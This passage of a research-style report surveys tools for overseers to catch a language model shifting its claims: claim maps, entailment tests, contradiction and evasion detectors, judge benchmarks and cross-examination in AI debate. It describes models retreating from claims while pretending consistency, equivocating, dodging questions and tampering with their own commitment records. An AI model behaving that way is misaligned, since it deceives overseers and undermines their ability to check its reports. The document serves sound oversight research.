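In the second version, GPT-4o had to work out the updates from raw text. The ReviseQA results in the table changed by no more than 2.3 percentage points. On the two shorter MemAB-FC streams, results for the three models tested changed by at most 1.5 points. GPT-4o also registered the removal in 4,355 of the 4,361 edits that withdrew a premise the conclusion depended on.

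The changes in those benchmarks are stated plainly, which makes them easier to extract than they would be in an argument. BEAM, a set of 20 long conversations on varied subjects, is harder, and both the map and retrieval scored low on it. The map did better on questions that depended on something later revised in the conversation, scoring 0.249 out of 1 against 0.202 for retrieval. When nothing relevant had changed, the two were about equal, at 0.347 and 0.353.

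The researchers also wrote a 13-turn conversation in which engineers trace a fault, and tested how well models identified the operations in it. With full definitions and periodic summaries of the map, Claude Sonnet 4 reached an F1 of 0.91 and GPT-4o reached 0.81. At the four turns where a claim's status changed or a new possibility came up, Claude Sonnet 4's F1 fell to 0.83, and it identified exactly the right operations only 30 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for GPT-4o. Four turns are a small sample, but an overseer most needs the software to get turns like these right.

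### What the guarantee covers

He and colleagues prove that their search finds every claim with a recorded link, direct or indirect, to the withdrawn one, and no others. The proof covers only links in the map, so if the Interpreter leaves out the link from S to H, the search will correctly find nothing in the map that depends on H, and the prediction of savings will stand.

Following the links is fairly easy once they are right. The search found exactly the right dependents in all 64 scenarios drawn from investigation files with known links. GPT-4o also got all 64 right when given only the relevant chain of evidence, and 61 when given the links for the whole case. Recovering the links from what people and models write is the difficult part, and no theorem covers that step.

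The system's treatment of silent revision shows how much depends on this step. By its definitions, "revise" requires the speaker to retract or contradict a claim explicitly. If the speaker merely gives a new value for something, the system records another observation, and the old claim can remain active beside it. For MemAB-FC, the researchers used a different rule, under which the newer fact replaces the older one. That is the right policy for answering questions about current facts. In an argument, however, it would accept a silent revision as a routine update. An overseer needs a third outcome, in which the software keeps both claims and reports that the speaker never acknowledged the change. (Deciding whether two claims really conflict is a separate problem.)

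### How merging can hide a shift

PERSUASIO discards a new sentence if it resembles an existing commitment, which keeps the store short. The information lost depends on which version of a claim comes first.

Suppose the store contains C1, that the drug prevents heart attacks, and the model then writes C3, which covers only patients who took it as prescribed. C1 already implies C3, so the platform would probably discard C3. The analyst could still hold the model to C1, but the store would not show that the model had begun to narrow its claim.

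The reverse order is worse. If the model starts with the careful version and later writes that the drug prevents heart attacks in general, the similarity check may discard the stronger claim. The store would then contain no evidence of this return to the bailey, and the model would appear to have been careful throughout.

*CREDENCE* (2026), another extraction tool, breaks single sentences into claims and also aims to avoid near-paraphrases among them. This does little harm within one sentence, but the same rule applied across a conversation would remove the pairs of claims that an overseer wants to compare. Linking near-paraphrases instead, as in the step-by-step example, keeps the record easy to search and preserves both wordings.

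An extractor can also erase a difference between claims by improving their wording or content. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) guards against this by prompting the extractor to copy claims exactly, even if they look wrong or contradict each other. This is meant to prevent a "silently corrected paraphrase" from being checked instead of what the model wrote. The same precaution is also useful for an overseer, who can add the restored context in a separate field.

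### An outside record

A system that keeps its own list of commitments can alter that list, by mistake or on purpose, as with the altered summaries Bensen warned about. In PERSUASIO's debates between models, each model labels its own sentences and updates its own commitment store. He et al. assume that an attacker can't change the conversation or the map, but someone has to ensure that this is true.

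Chang and Chang (2026), in *TRACE*, propose a format for records that nobody can edit in place. A correction is saved as a new version linked to the old one, and every field shows which process and inputs produced it. They compare the record to a flight recorder, which makes it possible to investigate a crash but doesn't fly the aircraft. Programs that use the record must also treat a missing or unreadable entry as a reason not to act. For example, a hospital's purchasing software would not place the order if the entry supporting the claim about heart attacks was incomplete.

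*TRACE* presents a design without experimental results, and it deliberately does not specify who writes the entries. If the questioned system writes them, a ban on overwriting protects only what the system entered. For example, the system could say "prevents heart attacks" but enter "lowers blood pressure", and the record would preserve the wrong claim.

The overseer needs to keep the transcript and the list of claims extracted from it outside the system's control. The transcript should contain the exact words of every message in order, and each claim in the list should point to the words it came from. A separate program should write the list, preferably using a different model, because a model that interprets its own earlier statements too generously may do the same when extracting claims from them. The program should extract the claims from each reply before it sees the next one, so that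 a later reply such as "I only meant blood pressure" can't influence how it reads the original claim.

The program still needs a way to record the questioned system's objections, since the extractor will sometimes be wrong. If the model denies at turn 7 that it ever claimed H, the program can add the objection next to the original entry without replacing it. The analyst can then read the sentence from turn 3 and decide whether the extractor misread it or the model is backing away from its claim.

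Extracting claims takes a lot of computation. GPT-4o used about 97,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) to build He and colleagues' map from a stream of 6,000 tokens, and about 495,000 for a stream of 32,000. Storing the exact words takes far less, so an overseer can keep every transcript and extract claims only where a dispute arises or the stakes are high. The overseer can also run a better extractor on old transcripts to correct earlier mistakes, which would be impossible if only summaries had been kept.

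## Comparing a later statement with an earlier one

The usual way to compare two of a model's statements is by entailment, because their wording doesn't reliably show whether they make the same claim. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "The drug prevents heart attacks in all patients" entails "The drug prevents heart attacks in patients over 80", but the second doesn't entail the first.

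### A test in both directions

To compare an earlier claim, A, with a later one, B, the overseer asks whether A entails B, then whether B entails A. If neither entails the other, the overseer also asks whether both could be true. In the examples below, A is "The drug prevents heart attacks in all patients."

| A entails B? | B entails A? | Could both be true? | Relation | Example of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
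| Yes | Yes | Yes | Restatement | "The drug protects every patient from heart attacks." |
| Yes | No | Yes | Weakening | "The drug prevents heart attacks in patients who take it as prescribed." |
| No | Yes | Yes | Strengthening | "The drug prevents heart attacks and strokes in all patients." |
| No | No | No | Contradiction | "The drug does not prevent heart attacks in patients over 80." |
| No | No | Yes | Change of subject | "The drug lowers blood pressure." |

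The last row is the retreat from the drug-trial dispute. The original claim, "prevents heart attacks," doesn't entail the later one, "lowers blood pressure," because a drug could prevent heart attacks in some other way, for instance by stopping blood clots. The later claim seems weaker only because it is easier to prove. The motte in a motte-and-bailey retreat need not follow from the bailey, so an overseer who looked only for weakening would miss this retreat.

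Most pairs of sentences in a report are about different things, so a change of subject alone is weak evidence of a shifted claim. The change is suspicious when the later statement replaces the earlier one, either by answering a challenge to it or by taking its place in a new draft.

The result of the comparison also depends on what both sides assume. Suppose the model has already claimed that the drug prevents heart attacks by lowering blood pressure. Given that, the claim that the drug prevents heart attacks entails the claim that it lowers blood pressure, so retreating from the first to the second counts as a weakening. An overseer should therefore note which background claims the comparison relied on.

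### From "the primary factor" to "one of several factors"

*RankJudge*, by Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), is a benchmark for language models that judge conversations. Its example of a subtle self-contradiction is an assistant that calls something the "primary factor" and later "one of several factors".

Suppose the assistant first wrote that high blood pressure was the primary factor in a group of heart attacks. If there were several factors, the most important of them was certainly one of several, so A entails B. B doesn't entail A, because some other factor could have mattered more. By the test, this is a weakening. (If there were only two factors, A could be true and B false, so even this short example needs an assumption.)

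In ordinary conversation, though, "one of several factors" suggests that none of them stands out, since a speaker who still thought one was primary would normally say so. Philosophers of language call this an implicature. If the overseer counts the implicature as part of the later claim, the two statements conflict, which is presumably why Tang and colleagues class the change as a contradiction. But a speaker can cancel an implicature without contradicting anything, by adding "and the most important one". A speaker can therefore use this wording to retreat, because the reader takes away a different claim that the speaker can deny having made. The overseer can settle the matter by asking whether the assistant still considers blood pressure the primary factor.

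### Why contradiction detectors miss weakening

Two claims contradict each other if they can't both be true. When a speaker weakens claim A to claim B, A entails B, so B is true whenever A is. The two are therefore compatible, unless A was impossible from the start. A contradiction detector that flags nothing is correct, and making it more accurate won't help detect the change. Checking whether A entails B won't help either, because it does. Only checking whether B entails A reveals that the speaker has dropped part of the claim.

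A later statement that is weaker than an earlier one is not evidence of a fault. A model's report may state on page one that a drug prevents heart attacks in all patients, and on page six that it does so in patients over 80, without withdrawing the first claim, because page six is about older patients.

Weakening a claim counts against the model when the model presents the weaker claim as the original. It might say "as I said" or "my point was only that", or it might put the weaker sentence into a draft and describe the draft as unchanged. The entailment test can't detect this, so the overseer has to check the transcript for what the model said about the change.

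The choice of which earlier claim to compare also matters. Suppose a model makes a strong claim, retreats to a weak one under questioning, and makes the strong claim again in its recommendation. The third statement looks like a harmless restatement of the first, but comparing it with the second shows that the model has returned to the stronger claim. Each new claim therefore needs checking against the most recent earlier version as well as the first.

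### Contradiction detectors

Researchers began building datasets of contradictions in dialogue because early chatbots would mention a dog in one turn and deny having pets in another. Dialogue NLI, which Welleck and colleagues published in 2019, consists of sentence pairs drawn from chats between people playing assigned characters. Each pair is labeled as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Assigning these labels is called natural language inference (NLI). A model trained on such labels can run the two-way test if the overseer gives it each pair twice, in opposite orders. If the model saw each pair only with the earlier statement first, it would label a weakening "entailment", which the overseer could mistake for a sign that the claim hadn't changed.

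To build the DECODE dataset (2021), Nie and colleagues had people write a final turn that contradicted something the same speaker had said earlier. They found that models detected contradictions in real chatbot conversations better when they compared the last turn with each earlier turn separately than when they read the whole dialogue at once. Both datasets consist mostly of small talk.

The system *SKG-Eval* (Shil and Samui, 2026) compares claims instead of whole turns. A language model extracts each claim as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "skipping breakfast", "slows" and "metabolism". It also marks whether the claim is a statement, advice or a hypothesis, and whether the relation can have several values at once. Ordinary software then compares each new claim with earlier claims about the same thing. It converts their relations and objects to lists of numbers to measure how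 similar they are, then goes through the checks below in order and uses the result of the first one that applies.

| Check | When it applies | Confidence in a contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Only one relation contains a word such as "not" or "never", and the objects are similar | 0.95 |
| Opposites | The relations are opposites in a fixed list, such as "increases" and "decreases" | 0.88 |
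| Guards | One claim is a statement and the other is advice or a hypothesis; the new claim only elaborates, diagnoses or offers a solution; or the two have too little in common | None, and the comparison stops |
| Numbers | The relations are similar but the numbers differ | 0.92 |
| Single values | The relation allows one value, such as a birthplace, and the values differ | Higher the less similar the values are |
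| Drift | The relations are similar and the objects are only partly alike | 0.45 or more |

The logic score for a turn is 1 minus the highest confidence found. If a model first claims that skipping breakfast slows metabolism and later claims that it has no effect on metabolic rate, the negation check applies and the score is 0.05. The system outputs both claims and the name of the check, so a person can see what caused the alarm.

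None of these checks tests whether the later statement is weaker than the earlier one. The similarity of two phrases is the same in either order, so it can't show which is the stronger claim. The number check would catch a change from "at least 30 per cent fewer heart attacks" to "at least 10 per cent fewer", but would report it as a contradiction, although the first claim entails the second. A change from "all patients" to "patients who took it as prescribed" would go undetected unless one of the other checks happened to apply.

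The drift check is also very sensitive. Even the weakest drift alarm lowers the logic score to 0.55, and any logic score below 0.60 caps the whole turn at 0.40, which is a failing mark. In one of Shil and Samui's examples, a move from skipping breakfast to carbohydrates gets a logic score of 0.55. They describe the turn as a pass, but by their published rule it should fail.

### A guard for announced revisions

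SKG-Eval is designed not to penalise legitimate changes. In its example, a user asks about a coffee brand with the slogan "Fueling your day" and then asks the assistant to change it to "Relax and unwind". The two slogans conflict, but the assistant has only followed an instruction. When the user's message contains a word such as "change", "replace" or "instead", the software identifies the earlier claims the user wants to revise and leaves them out of the comparison for that turn.

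This guard depends on what the user writes. If the drug-trial model wrote, "I withdraw my claim; the drug does not prevent heart attacks," the negation check would still apply, and the honest correction would fail it. If a user wrote, "That's wrong, change your answer to C," the guard might treat the model's giving in as an authorised update. An overseer would need a different guard, triggered when the model acknowledges the change. It should label the pair as an open revision and keep it in the record, because someone still has to check whether the model had a reason for the change and withdrew the conclusions that rested on the old claim.

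### How accurate SKG-Eval is

Shil and Samui tested the detector on SKG-Probe, a set of six conversations they wrote for the test. Five contain a planted conflict or drift, and the sixth contains a revision the user requested. The scores are F1, in per cent.

| Planted fault | SKG-Eval | GPT-4o with the full conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Changed number | 71 | 47 |
| Opposite relation | 77 | 59 |
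| Moderate drift | 80 | 64 |
| Strong drift | 82 | 70 |
| Negation | 89 | 62 |
| Average | 79.8 | 60.4 |

The test favours SKG-Eval because each conversation targets one of its checks. Switching off the negation check cut the F1 on negation from 89 to 41, which shows that the check works on these conversations but not that it would find negated claims in a real dispute. GPT-4o is an old model, and the researchers asked it to rate the overall quality of each reply from 1 to 5, with contradiction as only one consideration. A current model asked directly whether two claims conflict might do much better. One of the "strong drift" examples is also not a contradiction, because a person can both wash dirty dishes and sweep the kitchen floor.

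The evidence from longer conversations is somewhat better. On MultiChallenge, a benchmark of extended dialogues, SKG-Eval's scores for whole conversations had a rank correlation of 0.74 with human ratings, compared with 0.61 for GPT-4o. Replacing SKG-Eval's checks with a standard inference model lowered the correlation to 0.65. The human ratings covered relevance and usefulness as well as consistency. SKG-Eval cost $0.71 per 1,000 turns, compared with $27.10 for GPT-4o. Most of SKG-Eval's errors came from the extraction step.

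### Faults planted in a single turn

Tang and colleagues tested whether general-purpose models can find subtler faults. Each item in their benchmark is a pair of conversations about the same document: a machine-learning paper, a biomedical abstract or a company's annual report. One conversation is sound, and the other contains a single reply with one of seven faults, including self-contradiction, evasion, fabricated answers and unnecessary refusals.

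GPT-5.5 wrote the conversations from detailed instructions. For a self-contradiction, it had to restate an earlier correct claim in different words, changing a qualifier or the emphasis, so that a reader could notice the change only by comparing the two turns. For an evasion, it had to write a reply that looked knowledgeable but avoided the central question, for example by giving an exact figure for a minor result and omitting the main one. In the sound version of a self-contradiction pair, the assistant either keeps its qualifiers the same or states what has changed and why, so an announced change counts as correct behaviour in the benchmark.

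A judge model must identify which of two conversations is better, which turn contains the fault and what type of fault it is. It scores 1 if all three answers are right and 0 otherwise. With three turns and seven fault types, a random guess is right once in 2 × 3 × 7 = 42 attempts on average, compared with half the time if the judge only had to pick the better conversation.

After automatic checks, a partial human audit and the removal of the hardest items, which were the likeliest to have wrong labels, 652 of 1,200 pairs remained. The researchers rated 21 judges on the Elo scale used in chess, treating every pair as an opponent with a rating of its own. A judge rated J has this chance of getting a pair rated Q fully right:

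1 / (1 + 10^((Q − J)/400))

Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 1,959, and gpt-oss-20b came last with 762. On a pair rated 1,475, the formula gives Gemini a 94 per cent chance and gpt-oss-20b less than 2 per cent, so the choice of judge matters a lot. The most capable writer is not always the best judge. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked 11th, below the smaller Sonnet 4.6. Judges also did better on conversations they had written. When Opus 4.7 replaced GPT-5.5 as the writer, it rose to third and GPT-5.5 fell from second to seventh. An overseer should be wary of using a model to check its own transcripts.

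Weaker judges tended to overuse the evasion label. The worst of them applied it 41.6 percentage points more often than was correct, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's use of every label was within 2 points of the true share. The appendices show that the four weakest judges labelled many self-contradictions as evasion. The four strongest mostly classified self-contradictions correctly, and the only categories they noticeably confused were disorganised answers and failures to ask for clarification.

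Self-contradictions were harder for judges than fabricated answers and easier than disorganised ones. They also separated strong judges from weak ones well. Only two of the 96 self-contradiction pairs that passed the automatic checks produced the same result for all 21 judges, compared with 52 of the 156 fabricated-answer pairs.

The wrong label could lead an overseer to respond in the wrong way. An overseer would naturally repeat the question after an evasion, but after a self-contradiction they need to show the model both statements and ask which one it stands by. Better instructions may not prevent mislabeling. Tang and colleagues rewrote the prompt for Opus 4.7 four times, once with an instruction to prefer "self-contradiction" whenever a reply conflicted with any earlier statement, however minor. Opus 4.7 did not match the older Opus 4.6 with any of the rewrites.

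The judges also knew from the prompt that one conversation contained exactly one fault, an advantage an overseer lacks. In a smaller test, each judge scored single conversations from 1 to 10 without knowing whether there was a fault. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored sound conversations over 4 points higher than faulty ones on average, but the gap was less than 1 point for the three weakest judges.

### Same words, different meaning

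The entailment test can't detect equivocation, because a sentence always entails itself. If a system uses "the drug is effective" in two different senses, the test still counts the second use as a restatement of the first. The overseer has to detect the change of meaning first, for example with the substitution test based on Shackel's work or by asking the system which sense it meant.

Fallacy classifiers are not yet much help. In *Are LLMs Good Zero-Shot Fallacy Classifiers?*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested models on seven datasets of fallacious arguments without giving them any training examples. GPT-4's best F1 score, averaged over the types of fallacy, was 80 per cent on a dataset with five types and 53 per cent on one with 23. On news and posts about COVID-19, it was 25 per cent.

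Those are old results, but equivocation has remained difficult to detect. *Beyond Logical Forms* (2026) classifies fallacies using patterns that language models extract from examples. Circular reasoning was the easiest type for every model tested, while GPT-4.1-mini detected no equivocations. The difference makes sense because a circular argument repeats its conclusion among its premises, and a pattern can describe that repetition. An equivocation has the form of a valid argument, but a word changes meaning within it. *Follow My Lead* (2025) instead breaks the definition of each fallacy into yes-or-no questions. For equivocation, useful questions might be whether a key term appears twice, whether its meaning differs, and whether the conclusion depends on the meanings being the same.

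A judge can also be fooled by an equivocation. *Truth or Sophistry?* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) introduced LoFa, a benchmark of 1,952 factual questions and about 19,500 fallacious arguments for wrong answers. The researchers first checked that a model knew the right answer and didn't abandon it when they merely asserted a false one. They then presented up to three arguments using the same type of fallacy, repeating the question after each. The table shows how often models got through all three without switching to the wrong answer.

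| Model | Equivocation | Circular reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 29% | 93% |
| GPT-4 | 80% | 89% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 87% | 93% |

Larger Llama models resisted circular arguments better, but size made little difference to equivocation. These models are well behind current ones, and the test measures whether a model resists a fallacy, not whether it recognises one. Some models may have believed the invented facts in the arguments instead of falling for the fallacy, but that can't easily explain the gap between the columns, because the researchers gave the same invented facts to the writers of both kinds of argument. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step improved its resistance to most fallacies by 7 to 13 points on one set of questions.

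### Answers that avoid the question

There is more data on evasion, drawn from interviews with politicians. *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) cites research showing that politicians give clear replies to only 39 to 46 per cent of questions in televised interviews. The paper is one of several entries in a competition to classify answers from US presidential interviews between 2006 and 2023. *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) explains that the organisers split complex questions into single ones, then sorted the answers into clear replies, clear non-replies and ambivalent replies.

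In a clear non-reply, the speaker openly refuses to answer, says they don't know, or asks for clarification. Ambivalent replies are closer to the behavior an overseer worries about. The definitions below follow *CLaC at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), and the examples respond to a question about the drug trial, "Did the drug prevent heart attacks?"

| Label | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit | Gives the information without stating it directly | "Nine patients on the drug had heart attacks, and ten on the placebo." |
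| General | Too vague to answer the question | "The results were encouraging for cardiac patients." |
| Partial | Gives only one part of the answer | "There were no heart attacks among the youngest patients." |
| Dodging | Ignores the question | "The hospital should order before prices rise." |
| Deflection | Starts on topic, then makes a different point | "Heart attacks are a serious concern, and the trial shows a clear fall in blood pressure." |

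Even people studying the same dataset define these labels differently. The instructions in *CSE-UOI at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) describe deflection as staying on topic but shifting the blame to others. By that definition, the reply about blood pressure would not count as deflection. Changes of topic are hard to label consistently in other settings too. For *DeflectBench* (Kanke, 2026), two models labelled nearly 24,000 replies to claims. They agreed 94.9 per cent of the time on whether a reply contained a personal attack but only 84.5 per cent on whether it introduced an irrelevant topic, and no person checked which model was right.

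Results from political interviews may also carry over poorly to technical reports. *KCLarity at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) notes an earlier finding that models judged clarity better when an answer contained no named people, places or organisations, apparently because names require background knowledge. A trial report contains many names of drugs, tests and conditions.

An evasion classifier compares an answer with a question, so it can't detect a shift between two claims. If a model flatly denies what it said an hour ago, its reply is still clear. The classifier becomes useful after the overseer asks directly whether the model still holds the earlier claim. *Prompt-Based Clarity Evaluation and Topic Detection in Political Question Answering* (2026) gives a simple procedure for this. The classifying model first identifies the information requested, then decides whether the answer supplies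 all, part or none of it, and then chooses a label. If the drug-trial model replies to "Do you still claim that the drug prevents heart attacks?" with more about blood pressure, the second step should show that it hasn't answered the question.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms if real shifts are rare. Suppose an overseer uses a detector to compare 1,000 pairs of claims, of which 20 (2 per cent) contain real shifts. The detector flags 90 per cent of the real shifts (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 95 per cent of the other pairs (its specificity). It therefore flags 18 of the 20 real shifts, but it also flags 5 per cent of the other 980 pairs, which is 49 false alarms. Only 18 of its 67 flags, or about 27 per cent, are correct.

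In general, if p is the share of pairs that are real shifts, the share of flags that are right is

(p × sensitivity) / (p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)).

Changing one number at a time shows where an improvement would help most.

| Case | Real shifts flagged | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| Sensitivity of 100% | 20 | 49 | 29% |
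| Specificity of 99% | 18 | about 10 | 65% |
| 20% of pairs are real shifts | 180 | 40 | 82% |

Cutting false alarms improves the result far more than catching every real shift, which hardly changes it. A specificity of 95 per cent may be optimistic, because errors in claim extraction can make consistent statements look different before the detector compares them.

The overseer can also choose pairs of claims in which a shift is more likely. A report with 45 claims contains 990 possible pairs, most of them between unrelated claims. If the overseer compares only claims already linked as similar in the record, or a challenged claim with the reply to the challenge, there will be far fewer pairs to check and a larger share of them will contain real shifts. However, the overseer will miss any shift between two claims that nobody linked.

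A second detector could recheck the 67 flagged pairs. If it had the same accuracy and made its errors independently, it would keep about 16 of the real shifts and only two or three of the false alarms, so roughly 87 per cent of the remaining flags would be right. But two models are likely to misjudge the same ambiguous sentences, which would make the gain smaller. A person can instead read the 67 pairs in their original wording, which is far less work than reading 1,000. Until someone has done that, a flag is only a reason to question the model.

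## Cross-examining copies of the system

If an overseer objects to a claim before asking the model what it meant, the objection shows the model which meaning to avoid. Cross-examination gets around this by questioning a copy of the system saved when it made the claim, which cannot see anything said afterwards. In the drug-trial dispute, the analyst would question a copy saved just after the model wrote that the drug prevents heart attacks, and ask about that sentence before raising any objection.

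The idea came from experiments with people. In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI was studying debate, a protocol in which two AI systems argue for competing answers before a judge. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes how the team used human experts as stand-ins for the AI systems. One expert argued honestly for the right answer to a physics puzzle, another argued for a worse one, and a judge who knew less physics tried to pick the right answer. The team wanted judges to succeed more than 90 per cent of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

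### Evasion, then ambiguity

In the first debates, the experts took turns writing whatever they liked, up to 350 characters at a time. Even clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate could not reliably find the right answer. The dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or kept repeating the most persuasive part of their case. In one exchange, the honest debater asked whether the water around a melting iceberg would stay at the same level if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater asked what "varying" meant, then added a question of their own to take control of the conversation.

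The team responded by structuring the debates. In each round, both debaters set out an argument of two to four claims and objected to parts of the other's argument. A debater could concede or challenge an objection. One challenged objection became the subject of the next round, so the dispute narrowed until a judge could decide it. Whoever won the last round won the debate.

This made it harder to change the subject, but it exposed a second problem. Arguments were limited to 250 characters, too few to define an unfamiliar concept precisely. A dishonest debater could use a loose phrase, wait to see which claim their opponent attacked, and then say they had meant whatever was easiest to defend.

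The trick has a simple logical form. A debater argues:

1. X is true.
2. If X is true, then Y is true.
3. Therefore Y is true.

Suppose a debater claims X in step 1 and infers Y from X in step 2, but X has two readings. On the first reading, X is true but Y doesn't follow from it. On the second, Y follows but X is false. The debater adopts the first reading when the opponent attacks step 1 and the second when the opponent attacks step 2. Barnes and colleagues compare this to Shackel's motte and bailey. The drug-trial argument that relied on two senses of "effective" has the same form.

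The judge can't just rule against anyone who is ambiguous, because the honest debater has the same 250 characters and will be ambiguous too.

### Five primes up to ten

The four prime numbers up to 10 are 2, 3, 5 and 7. In the team's worked example, a dishonest debater must defend the claim that there are five. The debater splits the range in two and says there are three primes between 0 and 5, and two between 5 and 10. Both counts are correct only if "between" includes the numbers at the ends, which means 5 is counted twice.

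| What "between" includes | Three primes between 0 and 5? | Two primes between 5 and 10? | Can the two counts be added? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both ends | Yes (2, 3, 5) | Yes (5, 7) | No, because 5 is in both |
| Only the upper end | Yes (2, 3, 5) | No (7) | Yes |
| Only the lower end | No (2, 3) | Yes (5, 7) | Yes |
| Neither end | No (2, 3) | No (7) | No, because 5 is in neither |

No row has "yes" in every column, so the argument fails on every reading. But a debater who can switch rows can answer each objection. They can say that "between 5 and 10" includes 5 when the opponent disputes the second count, and that it excludes 5 when the opponent points out that the argument counts 5 twice.

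In the example, the honest debater asks a saved copy of the opponent to define "between 5 and 10" using the signs <, > and =. The copy answers that it means greater than 5 and no more than 10. That puts the argument in the second row, so the honest debater challenges the claim that this range contains two primes, and wins. If the copy had included both 5 and 10, the honest debater would have challenged the addition instead.

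### What sinks when an iceberg sinks

The iceberg debates show why the problem is harder in practice. An iceberg containing a large air bubble floats in a tub. One debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so water spills over the edge.

"The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and the air together. If it means the ice alone, its displacement does increase as the berg sinks, because more ice goes below the waterline. But the ice only fills space that the air filled before, so nothing spills. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase in displacement would make the tub overflow. But their combined displacement doesn't increase, because a floating object displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing.

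An honest debater can explain all this, but not easily in 250 characters to a judge who already finds displacement confusing. Barnes and colleagues say that pointing out the switch sometimes worked, but not reliably. They also list other ambiguities in the phrase "the displacement due to the iceberg", which might refer to displaced air as well as water, for example, or to the iceberg's downward force instead of its volume.

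With cross-examination, the honest debater asks a saved copy whether "displacement" refers to the ice alone or to the ice and air together. The copy doesn't know whether the honest debater will next attack the claim that displacement increased or the step from displacement to spilling. If it says "the ice", the honest debater attacks the step to spilling, and if it says "both", the claim that displacement increased.

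The copy could also refuse to choose. Barnes and colleagues suggest rephrasing the question and then showing the judge any further refusal. They also argue that a debater who won't say whether a claim is true shouldn't be allowed to rely on it later.

The team's rules limited each question and each answer to 200 characters. The copy dated from immediately after the debater wrote the text being questioned. The questioner could ask the same thing several times, perhaps ten, and quote whichever answer helped most. This happened outside the main debate, so the judge read only the quoted exchange.

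In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Barnes said the saved copy was one of the features that had made her more hopeful about debate. The published evidence is thin, though. The team says cross-examination seemed to help in practice and gives worked examples, but it doesn't report how often judges were right with and without it.

### From PSPACE to NEXP

The theoretical case is more precise and uses two classes of problems, which computer scientists define by the resources needed to solve them. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only moderately (as a polynomial) with the size of the problem, however long it takes. NEXP contains problems where a "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check, but the proof may be exponentially long. A problem described in 100 symbols could need a proof of around 2^100 steps, far more than anyone could read. NEXP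 includes all of PSPACE, and most computer scientists think it is much larger.

The 2018 paper that proposed AI debate proved that a judge with modest computing power could get correct answers to any problem in PSPACE from two debaters with unlimited power. Ordinary debate can't go beyond PSPACE, because a computer with enough memory to hold one transcript could try every possible debate in turn and work out who would win.

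The result relies on repeated halving. Suppose a dishonest debater falsely claims that a computation of about a billion steps ends in a certain state. The debater has to describe the state at the start, halfway through and at the end. If the start is right and the end is wrong, at least one half must contain a mistake, so the honest debater picks a half with a mistake and asks for its midpoint. After 30 halvings, a single step remains, and the judge can check it.

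This works only if the debaters can write out each state in full. If a state is too large for the judge to read, the debaters have to summarise it, and a summary fits an astronomical number of states. The dishonest debater can then interpret the midpoint one way when defending the first half and another way when defending the second, as in the iceberg problem, where there were only two readings.

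In theory, saved copies of the dishonest debater can expose changes in its claims. The honest debater can ask a copy from the start of the debate for one digit of the state at, say, step 700,000. The copy doesn't know which part of the computation is in dispute, so it can't adapt its answer. If copies usually give the same answer to each question, their answers together form a complete record of the computation, although nobody has written it down. The record leads to a false conclusion, so it must contain a wrong step. The honest debater steers the debate to that step, where the judge needs to see only the few digits involved. If the dishonest debater changes one of those digits, the honest debater can ask the early copies about it until one contradicts the new version.

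The method reaches NEXP because a huge proof can take the place of the huge computation. Complexity theorists found a similar pattern around 1990. A checker who questions one all-powerful prover can verify answers to PSPACE problems, while a checker who questions two such provers can verify answers to NEXP problems, provided the two cannot communicate. Police use the same principle when they interview suspects in separate rooms.

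The result depends on strong assumptions, including that the debaters have unlimited computing power. In a follow-up, *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano conclude that with realistic debaters a judge can trust only answers in a much smaller class called MA, because an argument can have a flaw that neither debater can find with a reasonable amount of computation. Roughly, answers in MA have a proof short enough to write out and check quickly, with some help from random sampling. The result also assumes that both sides play the game as well as possible. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* notes that even ordinary debate covers fewer problems if they don't.

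The honest debater must also know how the opponent's copies would answer, or it cannot tell which half to attack. The proof assumes this because the two debaters are copies of one model. A commenter objected that copies assigned to different sides might each focus on their own side and know little about the other's. Someone replied that the debaters should share internal states as well as the same trained model, so that each can see the other's thinking. That might be possible for two debaters run by one company, but an overseer questioning a model from outside has no such access.

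Later theory also uses "cross-examination" for a protocol in which one debater states the probability of each next step in a computation, and the other either accepts that probability or stops the debate to dispute it. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) analyses this protocol, which doesn't involve questioning a saved copy.

### Versions for people

Nobody can save a copy of a human debater, so Barnes and colleagues designed two substitutes. In the first, a debater who gets an unexpected answer can stop the debate. Both debaters return to the round where the claim appeared, the opponent confirms what the claim meant, and they replay the debate from there. Once they get through without stopping, each has correctly predicted the other's answers, which has the same effect as committing to the answers in advance. The method depends on good faith, because a losing debater could keep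 sending the debate back to an earlier round.

The second version uses teams of two. Suppose Ann and her partner Alan face Beth and her partner Bill. Alan and Bill leave the room while Ann and Beth debate. If Ann suspects that Beth has changed the meaning of an earlier claim, she can challenge Beth. Bill then comes in, reads the debate only up to that claim, including Beth's private notes, and answers the question himself. Alan then reads the whole debate and both answers, without being told who wrote which. If he identifies Bill's answer, Ann's team wins. He should be able to do so only if what happened later in the debate influenced Beth's answer.

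The team hadn't tried this version when it published the idea, and readers soon found problems. A guess between two answers is right half the time even if the answers are identical, so any debater who expects to lose should issue a challenge, even if the opponent has been honest. One commenter called this a fatal flaw and suggested that Ann should ask a yes-or-no question and win only if Beth and Bill disagree.

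That rule has weaknesses of its own, as the commenters recognised:

- **Abstruse questions.** Ann could ask something so obscure that honest teammates would probably disagree, along the lines of whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it.
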